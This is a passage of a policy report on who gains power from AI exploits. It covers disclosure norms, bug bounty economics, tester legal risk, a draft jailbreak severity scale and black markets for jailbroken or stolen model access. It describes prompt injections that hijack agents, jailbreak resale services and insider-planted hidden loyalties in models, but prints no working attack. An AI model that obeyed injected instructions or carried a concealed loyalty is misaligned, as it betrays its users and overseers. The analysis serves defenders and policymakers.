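| Outside exploit holder | Often one user or service, occasionally thousands of people | Hours to months, until someone repairs the flaw | High if the holder uses the exploit sparingly | Weak unless someone can identify the holder |
| Insider | Potentially every user of a model | Hours for the Grok edit, perhaps years for a hidden loyalty | Low for a crude change, high for a careful one | To the employer and the courts, but weaker for senior staff |
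| Provider | Every user of its closed models | As long as it runs them | Can often change a model without explaining how | To customers, courts and regulators |
| State | Every provider under its authority | Until officials or a court withdraw the order | The effects are visible, but the reasons may not be | To courts, the legislature and voters |

State power differs from private power because officials hold public office and citizens can, in principle, call them to account. This can be slow, as it was with the Fable 5 order. Members of Congress demanded the legal justification on 18 June, but Kessler didn't testify until July, after the government had withdrawn the controls. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and a technical basis. Such a process would make these decisions easier to challenge.

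### Whether outside skill is a minor source of power

Outsiders have much less power than providers, insiders and governments if power is measured by reach alone. The attacker who compromised Cline affected about 4,000 downloads over eight hours. If each download went to a different person who had the unwanted program for the full eight hours, the disruption totaled about 1,300 days.

4,000 people × one third of a day ≈ 1,300 days

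The Fable 5 suspension lasted about 18 days. Suppose a million people would have used the model each day, an invented figure that is deliberately low.

1,000,000 people × 18 days = 18 million days

The government's order therefore caused more than 10,000 times as much disruption by this measure. But losing access to Fable 5 for a day is usually less harmful than having an unwanted agent with full access to one's computer for the same time, and most customers could use an older Claude model in the meantime. The number of people affected also doesn't show who was held accountable for what happened.

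Outsiders seem to have the least control over what a whole system does. They can't decide which model employers use or stop its provider from fixing it, and they usually lose the exploit once it attracts attention. Amazon's researchers could influence the whole system only because a government acted on their report. An insider who secretly changed a model's loyalties could do more damage than any known exploit holder, though nobody has publicly documented such a case.

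The claim is less convincing from a victim's point of view. A company whose confidential email reaches a rival is harmed even if a government could have done something worse. Only a few people can change a leading model from inside, and their employers know who they are, whereas almost anyone can email somebody else's agent, and the provider may never find out who did. Outsiders therefore fit the accountability part of the definition of private power better than providers or states do, even though outsiders usually affect fewer people.

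Outsiders who can manipulate models can also limit the power of insiders and providers. Grok's users could spot the 2025 edit because the replies were so odd, but a hidden loyalty might appear only in rare situations. To find it, a tester would have to draw out behavior that its maker had trained the model to conceal, which takes much the same skill as jailbreaking. Providers that banned or sued everyone with that skill would reduce the threat from outsiders, but would also leave fewer people able to discover what an insider had done.

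## Disclosure norms for AI exploits

Someone who finds an exploit can keep it secret, share it with a closed group, tell the provider, or publish it. The choice affects who else can use the exploit, how soon the provider fixes the flaw, and how much power the finder has in the meantime.

| What the finder does | Who gains knowledge | Who loses an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the exploit | Nobody | Nobody, until someone else finds it |
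| Tells the provider | The provider | Everyone who holds the exploit, once the provider repairs the flaw |
| Tells everyone | Attackers and defenders at the same time | Secret holders, immediately |
| Shares it with a closed group | The group's members | The finder, who now has rivals, and outsiders, who know less than the members |

The effect of sharing an exploit with a closed group depends on whether any member can repair the flaw. Jailbreakers who swap prompts in a private chat increase the number of people who can use an exploit without making a repair more likely. Providers that warn each other can repair the flaw, though their customers may never learn that it existed.

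### How coordinated disclosure works for software

Software companies once disliked hearing about security flaws, and researchers who got no answer from them often published the flaws. After years of conflict, the two sides settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected company first and the public later, on an agreed schedule. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC) has acted as a go-between since 1988.

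1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
2. The company reproduces the flaw, and the coordinator looks for other products with the same weakness and warns their makers.
3. Everyone stays quiet for a limited period, traditionally a few months, while the companies write patches.
4. The companies release the patches, the coordinator publishes an advisory, and the finder can publish the details and take the credit.
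5. Users install the patches.

The time limit matters most for the balance of power because the company knows that the public will learn about the flaw whether or not it has acted. Without a limit, the company could acknowledge the report and leave the flaw in place for years.

Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* covers flaws that Anthropic finds in software it doesn't own. It sets a target of sharing details with defenders after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, with an allowance for the release of a patch. People who find flaws in Anthropic's own systems have less control over the date of disclosure. In its terms for them, Anthropic supports their right to publish but asks them to tell nobody until it confirms in writing that they may.

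### What is different about AI

A classifier trained to recognise a jailbreak only works most of the time, whereas a software patch can remove a bug completely. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a model learns from examples roughly where the line between allowed and forbidden requests lies, and no set of examples covers every request. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the Fable 5 bypass in more than 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts still got through, independently of each other, someone who repeated the technique 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success, unless Anthropic closed the account first. Publishing the details of a jailbreak after a repair is therefore riskier than publishing the details of most software bugs after a patch.

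Providers disagree about how much this matters. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google doesn't think disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because repairs need long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a provider block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's repair, which took less than three weeks, supports their argument, although it dealt with one narrow technique. Unlike software companies, providers of closed models also don't have to wait for users to install a patch.

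An exploit may also work on models from providers the finder never told. If the finder tells only one provider and publishes after that provider has fixed the flaw, the publication helps attackers exploit those other models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, found little evidence that providers share reports with their competitors. The finder therefore has to report the flaw to each provider, and Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

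OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes for reporting jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, whose participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether participants can warn a second provider about a jailbreak that also works on its models. If they can't, the provider that receives the report can fix its own model while its competitors' models stay vulnerable. Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no non-disclosure agreement and expressly lets people report the same jailbreak elsewhere.

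Results also vary from one run to the next. Suppose a jailbreak works on 10% of attempts, and an employee of the provider tries it ten times. There is a 35% chance that all ten will fail, and the employee may conclude that the report is wrong. The employee would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. A useful report therefore includes the number of attempts and successes, and exactly which system the finder tested. Providers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the finder reached it (for example through a website or another company's product) and the finder's location. Most reporting forms ask only for the name of the model.

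Finally, people disagree about what counts as a flaw. Longpre and colleagues define it broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy about the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. Providers' programmes are much narrower. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have and concentrate on traditional security problems, such as access to other users' accounts. A provider that accepts jailbreak reports can still dispute a particular one, as Anthropic did when it called the behaviour in Amazon's report a borderline case for its safeguards.

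Disclosure norms are least suited to model quirks, such as a hiring model's preference for a certain phrase. Such a preference is neither a jailbreak nor a security hole, and it doesn't clearly belong on any of the four provider forms that Longpre and colleagues examined, which were for vulnerabilities or safety incidents. Someone who discovers it could tell the employer, but employers seldom have a channel for such reports and can't retrain the model. Keeping quiet is easier, and an applicant who does so can use the phrase to improve their own chances.

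### Proposals for reporting flaws, and what came of them

In the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre of MIT and researchers from more than a dozen institutions proposed a system for reporting AI flaws. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarises the paper's three recommendations. People who find flaws should use a standard report and follow rules of good conduct, such as not harming users. Providers should promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. A "Disclosure Coordination Center" should pass reports to every affected provider and keep a public record of what each one did about them.

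All three ideas have made some progress since then.

| Proposal | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard flaw report | FLARE-AI, an online form released in July 2026 | Delivery to most of the intended recipients |
| Protection for testers | A voluntary framework from HackerOne, January 2026 | Protection in law, and on systems whose owners haven't joined |
| Disclosure centre | CERT/CC, which reviews reports sent through FLARE-AI, and a sharing agreement among some providers | A public record of flaws and repairs |

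The FLARE-AI form has up to 30 questions, six of them compulsory. It produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients, including providers whose models might have the same flaw, but the person reporting the flaw decides where to send it. At its launch the form was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

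Coordination is the most promising part. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts at CERT/CC will review FLARE-AI reports and, when they see a need, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. They can also assign a flaw one of the standard identification numbers that security staff already use to track software flaws. This would help a deployer that has built a service on somebody else's model and currently has no reliable way to learn of the model's flaws.

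The older channels show why a shared one might help. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by providers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. Only three let the finder stay anonymous, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. One of OpenAI's forms had seven questions, while the one from MITRE, an American research organisation, had 53. A long form helps the recipient judge a report quickly, but it also gives the finder a reason to abandon it and post the jailbreak on social media.

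A good reporting form doesn't guarantee that the provider will respond. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the address that xAI, now SpaceXAI, had set up for safety problems. He included redacted evidence that the jailbreak had produced detailed help with a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage providers from answering, since a record of the warning could help someone prove negligence. This is speculation, and an overworked safety team would explain the silence just as well. A finder who follows the rules and hears nothing must choose between keeping a dangerous exploit secret and publishing it.

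### Legal risk for people who test AI systems

American testers face three main legal risks: computer-misuse law, copyright law and the provider's terms of service.

In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The law itself didn't change, so a later administration could withdraw the policy, and companies can still sue. The policy also may not cover much AI testing. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, said that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). Testing whether an outsider can steal emails through an agent is clearly security research, but testing whether a model ranks older applicants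 lower or gives dangerous medical advice may not be.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office recommends exemptions every three years, and in 2024 it considered one for research on bias and other harmful output from generative AI. Supporters argued that the law prevented this research by barring testers from bypassing safeguards on online platforms, such as account checks. Opponents thought the exemption was too broad and premature.

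The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) recommended against a copyright exemption for AI security research. It found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, so an exemption wouldn't help. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes the office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, who described the obstacles as mostly terms of service and safety guidelines. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these decisions, disagreed. It thought the law didn't apply to most of the research but that some prompts might break it, and it gave weight to academics who said the uncertainty discouraged them.

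The Copyright Office's reasoning for the refusal implied that testers had less need of an exemption. Alger (2024), in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*, reported that the office had cleared several common techniques. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that other techniques may still be illegal, such as breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security. The office opened its next three-yearly round of exemption reviews in June 2026, and an existing exemption for good-faith security research is among those up for renewal.

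Terms of service are the most immediate risk, because a provider can enforce them without going to court. Looking for harmful output usually breaks a provider's usage policy, and the provider can close the tester's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that the implicit threat of a ban was already discouraging safety research. A ban is more serious for an academic who studies one company's models than for a hobbyist, because it can end the academic's work.

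A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. HackerOne (2026) published one for AI research in January. Organisations that adopt it agree not to take legal action, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party pursues them over authorised work. The promise covers only systems the organisation owns or controls. If a hospital adopts it, a researcher can safely test the hospital's chatbot, but the company that supplies the underlying model isn't bound by the promise and might still close the account of a researcher who tested that model directly.

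The promises also depend on what counts as good faith. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* excludes research done for extortion. A finder who warns a company that she will publish in 45 days also puts pressure on it. But an extortionist offers silence in exchange for something, while the finder will publish anyway and gains nothing by waiting. Good-faith testers therefore give up much of the private power that an exploit would otherwise give them.

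No company can promise immunity from criminal law. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime even if a tester only wants to show that a model can produce them. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues examined, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this. FLARE-AI asks about such material at the start and directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting it.

Legal risk falls mainly on people who mean to report what they find, because they must come forward. Someone who plans to use an exploit secretly has little reason to care about the detailed terms of a safe harbour. The risk also falls more heavily on amateurs than on organisations with lawyers and contacts inside the providers. FAR.AI has standing and contacts, but Gleave, who runs it, says providers still dispute how severe its findings are and decide alone when to act.

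### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Disputes over severity became urgent when the US government responded to Amazon's report and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

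An assessor scores the jailbreak on four measures and adds up the scores.

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The highest score is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
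- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. The assessor might raise it, for example, if the provider can't fix the flaw soon.

How much capability a jailbreak adds depends on when it is used. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been severe. One that does so today adds no capability, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour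 for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, and a harmless exercise like those in programming tutorials is rated CJS-0.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher spends four months finding a text that gets a leading model to give expert help with many kinds of cyberattack. Anyone with the text could paste it in and leave nearly all the work to the model. She reports it only to the provider. The table compares the likely results of her private report with those of posting the text online.

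| Measure | Confidential report | Same text posted online |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Highest, because it helps even experts | Highest |
| Breadth | High, because it works for many kinds of attack | High |
| Ease of weaponization | High, because the model does most of the work | High |
| Discoverability | Zero | Highest |

Anthropic's draft gives a discoverability score of zero to a technique that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. A confidential jailbreak therefore gets a lower total score, and perhaps a lower level, than a public one that can do the same things.

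The discoverability score makes sense for predicting how soon strangers will start using a jailbreak. It is a poor measure of the finder's private power over others, which depends on few people having the exploit. The score rises as a jailbreak becomes easier to find, while the finder's power falls.

A low score does little harm if the trusted researcher really is trustworthy and nobody steals her notes or finds the same text independently. But a criminal group that spent months of specialist work on a technique would also score zero if the provider learned of it without a trusted reporter. The assessor could raise the level, but Anthropic doesn't list the holder's character as a reason to do so. A separate note of who knows the technique, and since when, would be more informative than a single number.

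The scale could also reward researchers for publishing jailbreaks before they are fixed. If providers repair the highest-scoring jailbreaks first, a researcher who reports one confidentially may wait longer for a fix than one who posts hers online. Providers could avoid this by scoring a confidential report as if the technique were about to become public. They would need to ask whether the finder plans to publish, but among the systems that Longpre and colleagues examined, only CERT/CC's and Google's included that question.

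Other proposed scales treat secrecy in a similar way or leave it out. CNAS suggests judging a jailbreak partly by its "diffusion", which is lowest when only a single sophisticated team knows it and highest when anyone can copy the prompt. 0DIN scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, partly by how many models they work on. Anthropic's draft has no measure for that, so a technique that works on every leading model doesn't automatically score higher than one that works only on Fable 5. Someone who can jailbreak every leading model has more power and is much harder for any one provider to stop.

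### Publication and secrecy

Publishing an exploit immediately removes the advantage of anyone who was keeping it secret. It also puts pressure on the provider, warns deployers and lets other people check the claim. Longpre compares AI companies to the software companies that once preferred not to hear about bugs, and thinks the field learned then that "sunlight is the best disinfectant". But attackers can also use what is published. The attack on Cline, for example, followed a description that Khan had published about a week earlier.

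A rough way to compare the options is to multiply the number of people who could use an exploit by the number of days it keeps working. All the figures below are invented.

| What the finder does | People who can use it | Days until repair | Person-days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a provider that acts | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Tells a provider that ignores the report | 3 | 300 | 900 |
| Keeps the exploit | 3 | 300 | 900 |
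| Publishes at once | 2,000 | 3 | 6,000 |

With these figures, publishing at once is the worst choice, even if the provider would have ignored a private report. But if 20 people already secretly had the exploit, 300 days of silence would cause as much exposure as publication, and with more, publication would be better. How often people independently find the same exploit therefore matters as much here as it does for private power. Counting person-days also treats all holders alike, although three professional spies with 300 days could do more damage than 2,000 curious amateurs with three days.

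A common compromise is to publish the general findings and give the working attacks only to AI laboratories and government institutes. The recipients can repair the models or test the repairs, and everyone else learns that the problem exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want non-disclosure agreements to follow this pattern. Providers could keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but people who find attacks could describe their work in general terms after a repair or an agreed delay, and could warn governments and other affected providers at any time. Current agreements are much more restrictive. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to reveal even those already fixed without the company's consent.

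Barton-Cooper and Gleave find jailbreaks themselves, so they have an interest in more freedom to publish. Their complaint is still fair. Revealing a jailbreak is much less dangerous after a good fix but still embarrasses the provider, so an agreement that never expires continues to protect the provider's reputation when the public needs little protection.

Restricting attack data to laboratories and government institutes leaves small providers, deployers and independent academics unable to test their defences against attacks they haven't seen. Each report also makes members of the closed group better at both defending and attacking models. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has already arranged for its members to share information about jailbreaks. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026)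 describes a broader proposal, drafted by Nvidia, Cisco and others, for a confidential channel to report AI security incidents and near misses.

Governments may also want to use the attacks themselves. CNAS proposes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency jointly receive new jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and decide when the public should hear about them. This would have given officials a better basis for judging Amazon's report. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so a jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks could be useful to it as long as the flaw remains unfixed. Handing over the exploit would then transfer power from a private party to a government agency, which would decide how long the flaw lasts.

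A central collection of unrepaired flaws would also attract thieves. FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports, but a coordinator that tests jailbreaks and tracks repairs has to store the reports it receives.

Government testers sometimes publish their own attack methods. The UK AI Security Institute published a paper on its automated jailbreaking technique in February 2026, and CNAS credits the technique with making jailbreaks easier to find again. But the later successes CNAS mentions were all the institute's own, so they don't show that the paper helped attackers.

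A fixed deadline for disclosure would reduce many of these problems. If a closed group must publish something after, say, 90 days, its advantage is temporary, and its members know that outsiders will eventually judge how they used it. They need not publish a working attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest publishing figures for each model on how many jailbreaks people reported, how severe they were and how long the repairs took. Outsiders could use those figures to estimate how long an exploit holder usually keeps an advantage, which they can now only guess from the few cases that become public.

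## Bug bounties and the sale of exploits

A finder can also sell an exploit, either to the provider or to someone who wants to use it. In a bug bounty, the provider pays the finder to give up private knowledge of the flaw and gets a chance to repair it.

A finder who sells an exploit to the provider still knows how to use it. The exploit keeps working for the finder, and for anyone else who has discovered it, until the provider acts on the report, so payment alone does not stop anyone from using it.

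### When reporting pays

Someone who cares only about their own interests will report an exploit if:

chance of payment × bounty + value of reputation > gain from keeping or selling the exploit − expected penalty

Reputation matters most to people who work in security under their own names. Anthropic, for example, publicly credits people who find flaws, if they agree. A criminal who uses a pseudonym gains little from such credit. People who report flaws in good faith can also face legal risk, which safe harbours reduce.

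Many people don't make this calculation. Adnan Khan reported the flaw in Cline's bot and got no answer. But providers should worry most about people who would rather have the money.

### What the programmes pay for

The top reward for a universal jailbreak has risen quickly. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one that exposed dangerous knowledge in fields such as chemical and biological weapons. It raised the maximum to $25,000 in 2025 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). In July 2026 OpenAI doubled its reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of biological safety tests, and it may give smaller awards for partial success (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's programme, the Bio Bounty, is private. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

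*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that critical software flaws in OpenAI's main products now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and exceptional ones up to $100,000. Finders get more for a high-quality report and for a record of earlier ones. Jailbreaks almost certainly don't qualify, since the rewards are for software vulnerabilities and OpenAI handles jailbreaks through private programmes. Someone who finds an exceptional flaw in ChatGPT's code can therefore earn more than three times as much as someone who gets the model to help with a biological weapon. One possible reason is that a programmer can fix the software flaw permanently.

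Attacks on other people's agents fall between software flaws and jailbreaks. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty covering prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent (OpenAI 2026). The top reward is $7,500, according to Tom Quinn's report on the launch. Google's programme for AI flaws, launched in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections as excluded too. But Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000* gives an indirect injection that unlocks someone's smart lock as an example that qualifies, so Google seems to care more about an attack's result than its technique.

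Microsoft similarly pays nothing, in most cases, for a prompt injection in its Copilot assistants that doesn't affect the security of anyone but the attacker. Both companies pay for exploits that give what political theorists call "power over" other people, and mostly not for those that give only "power to" do something. Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities* put the Copilot rewards at $250 to $30,000 in 2025.

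Anthropic's public programme on HackerOne covers flaws in its infrastructure and code, and it asks people to email jailbreaks to a separate address. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme for jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. It announced no reward but promised that a team would watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

Contests also pay people who find exploits. In October 2026 Gray Swan launched its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the startup Reflection AI funded the prizes.

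| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks of a biological safety challenge | $50,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents and other AI abuse, but not jailbreaks | $7,500 | Public |
| OpenAI security bounty | Software flaws | $172,000 with bonuses | Public |
| Anthropic on HackerOne | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Varies | Public, but finders stay silent until Anthropic agrees |
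| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme | Jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks | None announced | Through HackerOne, with no non-disclosure agreement |
| Google AI programme | Security flaws in AI products | $30,000 (2025) | Public |
| Microsoft Copilot | Flaws that affect other users' security | $30,000 (2025) | Public |
| Gray Swan contest | Indirect prompt injections | $300,000 in total | Public |

These programmes leave a large gap. OpenAI pays for a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least half the time. A report of an attack that works one time in ten earns nothing, though a criminal could still harm many people by sending the attack widely.

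No programme clearly pays for model quirks either. OpenAI might consider a report of one case by case under its Safety Bug Bounty, if the quirk led directly to harm and OpenAI could take a definite step to fix it. A phrase that moves a job application up an employer's ranking would probably not meet that standard.

### A $7,500 reward against a $40,000 exploit

The shop owner's phrase in the earlier example was worth $40,000 to her if it worked for two months, and $2,000 if the provider repaired the flaw in three days. Because the phrase is a quirk, she would get no bounty for reporting it, so in either case she makes more money by keeping it to herself.

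Suppose instead that a fraudster finds a prompt injection that makes other people's shopping agents buy from him. It earns the same $20,000 a month as her phrase and works often enough to qualify for OpenAI's full $7,500 bounty.

| | Repair after two months | Repair after three days |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from keeping the exploit | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| Reward for reporting it | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Better choice, on money alone | Keep it, by $32,500 | Report it, by $5,500 |

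The break-even point is about eleven days, so he should keep the injection if he expects it to last longer. OpenAI could change his mind by raising the reward above $40,000. Quick repair can partly substitute for a higher bounty, because if OpenAI found and fixed such flaws within ten days without his help, keeping the injection would be worth only about $6,700.

Redirecting other people's purchases is also fraud, and a 10% chance of a $325,000 penalty would cancel the advantage of keeping the exploit for two months. The shop owner faces no such penalty because she has only written a product description.

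Doubts about payment, by contrast, make the fraudster more likely to keep an exploit. If he thought he had a one in four chance of getting the $7,500, the offer would be worth $1,875 to him, and he would keep even the exploit that lasts three days.

He might also use the injection for a while and then report it. Anthropic discourages this by paying only the first person to report a flaw and forbidding any use beyond what is needed to prove it exists. But suppose OpenAI also paid only the first reporter, and there was a 10% chance each week that someone else would report the flaw first. Waiting a week would cost him $750 in expected reward, but using the injection during that week would earn him more than $4,500. A first-report rule mainly hurries people who had no other use for the exploit, and most of them would probably have reported it anyway.

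### Whether it pays to look

Exploits for the best-defended models are now expensive to find. Someone deciding whether to look for one has to consider that cost, but someone who already has one can ignore it.

A run of FAR.AI's toolkit against GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than $14,000 without producing a universal jailbreak. The Bio Bounty now covers GPT-5.6, but an outsider who expected to spend $14,000 would need a 28% chance of winning its $50,000 reward to break even. In Anthropic's tests, participants worked for a total of about 1,736 hours on the production version of its classifiers and found no universal jailbreak. A $50,000 reward for finding one in the next hour would have come to less than $29 per hour of the group's work. This is only a rough guide, because it combines one company's test with another's reward. But a professional could probably earn more from ordinary security work, with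 less risk of earning nothing.

A contest pays for smaller successes, so entering is less of a gamble. Most of the money may still go to a few people. In Gray Swan's earlier contest, the top 50 of 464 participants had about 88% of the successes. If the new contest drew the same field and paid in proportion to success, those 50 would get about $5,300 each on average, and the other 414 about $87.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models. Agents are harder to set up and attack than chatbots, so the work takes more technical knowledge than it did in 2024, when the best performer on Gray Swan's platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson's company sells the services of skilled attackers, so he has a reason to stress how scarce they are. But his account fits the evidence that safeguards have reduced the number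 of attackers.

### Other buyers

The illegal market sells ways past a model's safeguards and, separately, access to the model itself, usually through an account that somebody else pays for. A customer who buys only access still faces the safeguards.

The trade in stolen access is better documented. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes thefts that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated this year. The thieves stole companies' cloud credentials and ran AI models at the companies' expense. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several cases the thieves switched on the AI service themselves because the victim had never done so. Charges at some companies passed $100,000 in a day.

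Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that some people break into companies while others resell the stolen access through gateways that Google calls "LLM Mixers". The gateways pool access from many victims and sell it to subscribers. According to Muncaster, Google expects this market to keep growing.

Known prices are low.

| What the seller offers | Price |
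|---|---|
| Unlimited access through Jet Night, which Google believes runs on stolen keys | About $60 a month |
| "Unlimited premium AI" advertised on Reddit, source unknown | Around $20 a month |
| Accounts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models on the dark web | Up to 97% below the normal price |

*LLMjacking*, by the security engineer Marc David (2026), gives the first two prices. The discount comes from *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese article by 龙 about an interview that Google's chief threat analyst gave to the Financial Times. At the full discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6.

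These sales hurt victims far more than they help sellers. In one case, a service that charged about $60 a month left a company with almost $1 million in model costs. The service probably earned only a fraction of that, since it would have needed nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions to match it. The thieves held something close to private power, because the victim hadn't consented and couldn't easily find out who was responsible, but they got it by stealing credentials rather than by manipulating a model.

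Resold access also helps people who manipulate models. Closing accounts is one of a provider's main defenses against jailbreakers, but an account bought from a reseller belongs to someone else, and some sellers replace banned accounts for free. Stolen access also lets attackers make many attempts while someone else pays. One thief sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, nearly twice as many as the 464 people in Gray Swan's earlier contest made in three weeks. The thief's requests weren't necessarily attacks, but the volume matters because persistence explained most of the success in that contest.

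Other resellers serve customers whom the providers won't accept. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes roughly six businesses in one Beijing office building that sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, which their makers don't allow in China. The businesses advertise openly and pass requests through accounts registered abroad. Many of their customers may only want a good chatbot.

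Some services sell a way past the safeguards. In August 2026, Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reported on Kriminal.ai, a chatbot that its makers market to criminals with the promise of "no filters, no guardrails". The security company ThreatDown found that it resells jailbroken access to Grok. Anyone can find the service through Google, and it has a public page with five price levels.

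Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 shows how the sale of stolen access can combine with the sale of methods for misusing AI systems. In February 2025, Microsoft said that members had used exposed customer credentials to get into AI services, including Microsoft's, then changed what the services would do and resold access to them. Buyers also got instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. By Microsoft's account, some members built the tools and others adapted and supplied them, so users didn't need the skills to do either. Microsoft sued in a US court, which allowed it to seize a website the group relied on.

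The trade now seems to matter for ordinary cybercrime. In November 2026, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks by people using cheap open models or illegally resold access. The agency found the attacks faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind. That suggests many buyers want more computing power for familiar attacks and don't need a rare jailbreak.

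*В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026), a December report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, describes dark web sellers passing off ordinary models as special hacking tools. Experts it cites say the customers are overpaying for models with their safeguards intact. An advertisement is therefore poor evidence that a working jailbreak exists.

All of these prices are for services, not for a jailbreak itself, so it is impossible to say whether a criminal would pay more than $50,000 for a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is awkward to sell outright. Buyers want to see it work before paying, but once they have seen the text, they no longer need to buy it and can resell it. A subscription solves this because customers send requests and get answers without seeing the technique. The seller can also quietly replace the technique when the provider blocks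 it.

At $60 a month, 70 subscribers would bring in slightly more than $50,000 a year. Running a criminal service costs money and carries legal risk, so the Bio Bounty would still tempt many people who could run one. But the bounty pays once for each success, while the service pays for as long as its owner can keep finding techniques that work, so a bounty is least likely to attract skilled criminals who already have customers.

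### Who gains power from a bounty

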